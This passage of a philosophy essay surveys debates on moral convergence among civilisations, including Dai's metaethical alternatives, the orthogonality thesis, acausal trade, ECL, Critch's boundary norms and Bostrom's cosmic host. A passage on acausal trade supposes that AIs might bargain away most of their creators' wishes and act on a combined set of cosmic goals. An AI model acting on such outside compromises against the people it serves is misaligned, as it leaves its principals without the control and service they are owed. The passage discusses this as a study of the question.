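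Suppose both now learn that the universe is small and nobody else lives in it. T has nothing left to gain from restraint, so it starts mining. M still leaves its planet alone, and would change its mind only if it found a flaw in its moral reasoning. The microbes have nothing to offer anyone, so bargaining protects them only as long as some other civilisation cares about them.

### Dai's six alternatives

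Dai finds each of the following plausible. The labels are his own attempt to match them to academic philosophy.

| Alternative | What would be true | Would powerful civilisations share values? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Realist and internalist | There are facts about what to prefer, and species that build intergalactic civilisations tend to discover them | Mostly |
| 2. Realist and externalist | There are facts about what everyone should value, but they motivate only part of each mind | In part |
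| 3. Relativist | There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and intuitions into preferences | Only if they started with similar drives |
| 4. Subjectivist | There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection settles on one answer | Only by coincidence |
| 5. Moral anti-realist | Reflection can take the same person to quite different answers, though there are still facts about rationality | Only by coincidence |
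| 6. Normative anti-realist | There are no facts even about what is rational | Only by coincidence |

Alternative 1 links power to shared values most closely. Alternative 2 weakens the link, because beings whose moral side does not fully control them would build successors that also keep some of their other values. Alternatives 3 to 6 remove the link. Under alternative 3, two civilisations could make no philosophical mistakes and still disagree because they evolved with different drives. Under alternative 5, even one person's conclusions might depend on whether she drank coffee before she started thinking.

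Alternatives 3 to 5 still allow facts about rationality, so powerful civilisations might share a decision theory but no goals. Bargaining would matter most then. Under alternative 6, a bargain would be harder to reach, because the parties might follow different decision theories and have no way to show which was right.

One commenter on the essay pointed out that even without normative facts, preferences could be similar if evolution favoured the same ones everywhere. Dai wondered how evolution could lead anyone to normative facts, if there are any, and the reply was that it does so the same way it leads them to physical facts. The comparison is doubtful, because misjudging the height of a cliff can kill an animal, while being wrong about what it owes to strangers may help it leave more descendants.

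### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

A civilisation could discover a moral fact and ignore it. Buhler's post, *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference*, quotes the essayist Brian Tomasik as saying that he would read a book containing the moral truth out of interest but feel no obligation to obey it. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that any fact would motivate every possible mind that knew it. He thinks people who believe in such facts mistake the effect some facts have on humans for a property of the facts themselves.

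In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a more general claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal (something an agent values for its own sake). On this view, a superintelligent AI could understand ethics perfectly and care only about paperclips. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) compares Bostrom's position to David Hume's view that skill in choosing means is compatible with any end. It contrasts both with Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hoped that the ability to reason might also bring moral insight.

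Buhler replied that Dai's suggestion would require the orthogonality thesis to be almost completely false, which seems too strong. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which almost every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak version, in which each pairing is possible in some environment. The paper's counterexamples apply only to the strong version. Neither version implies anything about how common each pairing is, and alternative 1 requires only that powerful paperclip maximisers be rare. The thesis does remove one reason to expect them to be rare, namely that intelligence alone would correct a bad goal.

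*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the thesis separates intelligence from values too sharply. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence has values built into it. An evolved species is therefore unlikely to care only about paperclips. The argument does not show that evolved species would agree, since they need different things. It also may not apply to AIs that replace the species that built them. A commenter on Buhler's post thought the thesis was almost certainly false for some processes that produce minds, such as natural selection, but possibly true for others, such as certain ways of training AI.

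Civilisations might also settle on a few different sets of goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an AI that keeps revising its goal as moving through a space of possible goals, and considers where it could stop. It could stop almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if every mind would eventually accept an objective morality. If there are a handful of stopping places, where a civilisation ends up would depend on where it began.

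### Would reflection bring civilisations together?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that people with advanced AI would converge on an accurate moral view and act on it. People today agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, a person who wants the most intense pleasure and a person who wants to satisfy her deepest preferences will start to want very different lives. People also agree today because they have practical reasons to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

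They also compare moral reflection to a partly random walk. Suppose two people start from the same spot, and each takes n one-metre steps in random directions. The typical distance between them is then about

√(2n) metres,

which is 4.5 metres after 10 steps and 45 metres after 1,000. People today may agree only because they have not yet reflected for very long.

But if something also pulls both walkers towards the same point, taking them 5% of the way there with each step, the typical distance between them never grows beyond about 4.5 metres. Moral facts could have this effect if they influenced careful thinkers even slightly, but so could a shared bias. Superintelligent advisers would remove some disagreements by correcting factual mistakes and faulty logic. According to Forethought, people who started with different values and different ideas of how to reflect might still disagree.

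Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if humanity reaches a very good future, it will most likely be through partial agreement combined with trade. They are writing about the descendants of one species. Civilisations that evolved separately would start with values further apart, so they would need to bargain even more.

### Deals before anyone exists

The most sweeping bargain would include everyone who might have existed. Nesov's counterfactual trade is a small example, in which the one agent that comes to exist can make 10 units for itself or 30 for the absent agent. If each agent had an even chance of existing, a deal that counts both sets of values equally directs the one that exists to maximise

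½ × (value to the first) + ½ × (value to the second).

The agent that exists therefore serves the absent one. With more possible agents, the sum has more terms, but every agent still maximises the same sum. They would all act as if they had the same values, whatever they originally wanted.

In a 2017 series of posts on acausal trade, Stuart Armstrong doubted that an agent has any reason to keep such a deal. An agent that exists gives up 10 units and receives nothing. Parfit's hitchhiker can benefit from becoming someone who pays, because she can do so before the driver decides whether to rescue her. But an agent can't make plans before it exists, and once it exists, the deal is already a loss.

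A follower of UDT could answer that the agent should choose before taking its own existence into account. Armstrong replies that an agent that refused the deal would never find it profitable to change its mind, and that humans are not ideal decision-makers and need not build AIs that accept it. The dispute over counterfactual mugging is much the same. Armstrong thinks that someone who first hears of that problem after the coin has landed tails has no profit motive for paying either. Anyone who would pay in that case already accepts that she should sometimes honour a bargain that can no longer benefit her.

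Armstrong also raises practical doubts. The parties would need to agree on how probable each possible agent was. They would also need to exclude logically impossible agents, which could take a lot of work.

He allows three exceptions. If someone simulated the agents beforehand and let them negotiate, an agent that could not tell whether it was in the simulation might gain by agreeing. An agent would also gain by complying if a large network of agents enforced the deal. And if every possible world is real, as modal realists believe, the absent partners exist, and an agent that cares about their worlds can trade with them as it would with any distant civilisation.

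### One compromise morality

Agents that already exist might reach a similar result through ECL. A commenter on Critch's post *Acausal normalcy* argued that ECL implies a single best compromise morality, because anyone who departs from it misses out on gains from trade. The commenter concluded that a person's own values should barely influence what she does. If 101 value systems are equally common and count equally, hers gets less than 1% of the weight in the compromise.

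A LessWrong discussion reached the same conclusion about AIs. If most AIs trade acausally, each will bargain away most of its influence over its own region and act on a combined set of goals. One participant noted that the same is true of ordinary trade, since perfect bargaining leads everyone to maximise a single measure of welfare, in which each party's welfare is weighted by what it brings to the deal. Another found the outcome rather horrifying, because people might build an AI that faithfully served their considered wishes and then find that it almost entirely ignored what they had thought they wanted.

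To follow the same compromise, civilisations must use the same weights. Suppose that a civilisation can produce either 3 units of art or 4 units of relief from suffering, and that the compromise gives art weight w and relief weight 1 − w. Art is the better choice if 3w exceeds 4(1 − w), which means that w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. A civilisation that estimates w at 0.6 makes art, and one that estimates it at 0.5 relieves suffering. Both are trying to follow the same compromise, but they differ on how common lovers of art are. Even with identical estimates, they would have to choose the same bargaining rule, and A and B had no assurance that they would.

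### Norms instead of merged values

Critch thinks agreement on norms is more important than individual trades. In *Acausal normalcy*, he suggests that civilisations that have no contact with each other can work out which norms would be acceptable to civilisations in general. He thinks moral philosophers have long done something like this, since they try to work out what people would agree to if they reflected on how to behave. A norm that many civilisations follow is easier for others to guess, so more of them have reason to adopt it.

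Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries. Cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders all partly separate what happens on one side from what happens on the other. Respecting a boundary means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side before crossing it. Under this norm, aliens would get our consent before visiting the Earth, and distant civilisations would get it before filling our region with copies of themselves. Critch expects such norms to be common because moral beings need boundaries to exist and function, but he doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey these norms automatically.

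Dai asked why civilisations would settle for norms instead of working out their ultimate values and merging them. Critch replied that merging leaves an agent vulnerable. If everyone maximises the sum of all preferences, a party that has altered itself to make its preferences 1,000 times as strong gets almost everything. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, the same alteration brings it nothing. The parties therefore need rules about whether and how to merge, which Critch regards as rules about boundaries. His reply explains why norms would have to come first, but gives little reason to think that civilisations would stop at norms.

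Critch developed the idea in 2026 in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. He starts with two people who have agreed to meet in Paris the next day but have not named a time or place and can no longer contact each other. If each knows that the other is guessing too, both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. He then imagines asking members of every kind of civilisation whether some act is good or bad, when all of them know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. If "bad" is even slightly more likely to occur to them, everyone has a reason to choose it, so they agree far more closely than they would in an ordinary poll. Critch calls an act "Schelling-good" if they would answer "good", and stresses that this does not mean the act is good.

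The method depends on one answer standing out, and sometimes none does. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone in the same place does it. Critch responds that civilisations can reason from common ground, because norms that help societies survive and grow at every scale will tend to have more followers. This would rule out norms that ruin the societies that adopt them, but it would not settle which of two equally effective norms to adopt.

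Which answer stands out also depends on who is answering and how the question is put. One reader reported that an AI model asked about the Paris meeting chose the Eiffel Tower in English and the square in front of Notre-Dame in French. A commenter on *Schelling goodness* imagined a civilisation that happily steals from outsiders. Its members might accept that "stealing is bad" is the answer most beings would give, but find the question unnatural. If the question were split in two, they would expect agreement that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Similarly, civilisations that all accept respect for boundaries may still disagree about whose boundaries count.

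### The cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft paper by Bostrom (2024), draws on both convergence and bargaining. By "cosmic host" he means the agent or agents whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs, beings simulating our world, or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists.

The host's members might have similar preferences because similar pressures shaped them, or different preferences and coordinate by modelling one another's choices. Bostrom also mentions that when civilisations fail to give AIs the values they intended, nearly all the AIs might end up with similar values. The host's members would then share values that nobody had reached by philosophy.

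The host could influence people in places it cannot reach. If they care about what happens in places it controls, it can make events there depend on how it expects them to act, which gives them a prudential reason to follow its norms. Bostrom thinks there may be moral reasons too. Morality might partly consist of these norms, or people might owe the host some deference, as a strong passenger in a shared sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else has asked for that. The host might also know more about ethics than humans do, as it does about almost everything else.

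This last reason is weaker if the orthogonality thesis is true. The host's members might know a great deal about ethics but not care about it, and their norms would then be evidence of what they want rather than of what is right. Bostrom says that we can expect superintelligences to follow cosmic norms if the reasons for doing so are prudential, but that if the reasons are moral, they may also need to care about morality for its own sake.

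No one knows how much say each member has in setting the norms. Bostrom lists several possibilities, including one vote per person, one per civilisation, one per joule of energy, and extra votes for the powerful. He thinks humans should not insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to them.

### What the powerful stand to gain

A very powerful civilisation may have little reason to bargain with weaker ones. It could offer them small amounts in return for the little they can do, but it would not need to share its values with them or give them much say. The commenter who derived a single morality from ECL thought that an agent that knew it was all-powerful would probably have no interest in cooperating. Another reader asked Critch why aliens should hesitate to visit Earth, given that humans can contribute so little.

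One reply is that even powerful agents can rarely be sure how they rank. Suppose that T could gain 10 units by plundering weaker neighbours. It thinks there is a 10% chance that a much stronger agent is in a position to take 1,000 units from T. If T's restraint makes such an agent more likely to show restraint too, by a probability of x, T expects to save

0.1 × x × 1,000 = 100x

units by leaving its neighbours alone. Restraint is worthwhile if x exceeds 0.1. But if T comes to think that the chance of a stronger agent is only one in a thousand, restraint saves it at most 1 unit, and T should plunder. Bostrom makes a related point, that some prudential reasons for acting morally depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation might no longer have.

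The commenter accepted that uncertainty about rank and customs of punishing those who break agreements both help, but saw no reason why they should exactly cancel out differences in power. The commenter therefore expected the wishes of powerful beings to count for more in any compromise. M, which cares about other beings for their own sake, would spare its neighbours at any level of power.

### Guessing what aliens value

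Human guesses about what other civilisations would value may be parochial. The same commenter had read widely about moral philosophies and found that hardly any opposed reducing suffering, except in special cases such as punishment. Reducing suffering therefore seemed like a goal most beings could accept. The commenter also thought that most beings probably learn from something like reward and punishment, because they are much smaller than their surroundings and cannot know everything in advance. But all the philosophies were human, and a being that learns from punishment need not care whether others suffer.

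Dai suggested to Critch that most of the agents involved in acausal trade may be AIs that civilisations like ours created by accident, which would make their wishes even harder to guess. In the LessWrong discussion of AIs that trade, one participant argued that even an unlikely set of values can matter. If it has a one in a thousand chance of arising at all, but would then arise a million times, the expected number of agents with those values is 1,000. Another participant doubted, though without much confidence, that anyone could identify such values by reasoning alone.

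Bostrom advises imagining how moral questions would look to observers with other evolutionary origins, and perhaps saving resources until humanity knows more. He adds that waiting helps only if the people or AIs who eventually decide are still disposed to follow cosmic norms once they learn them.
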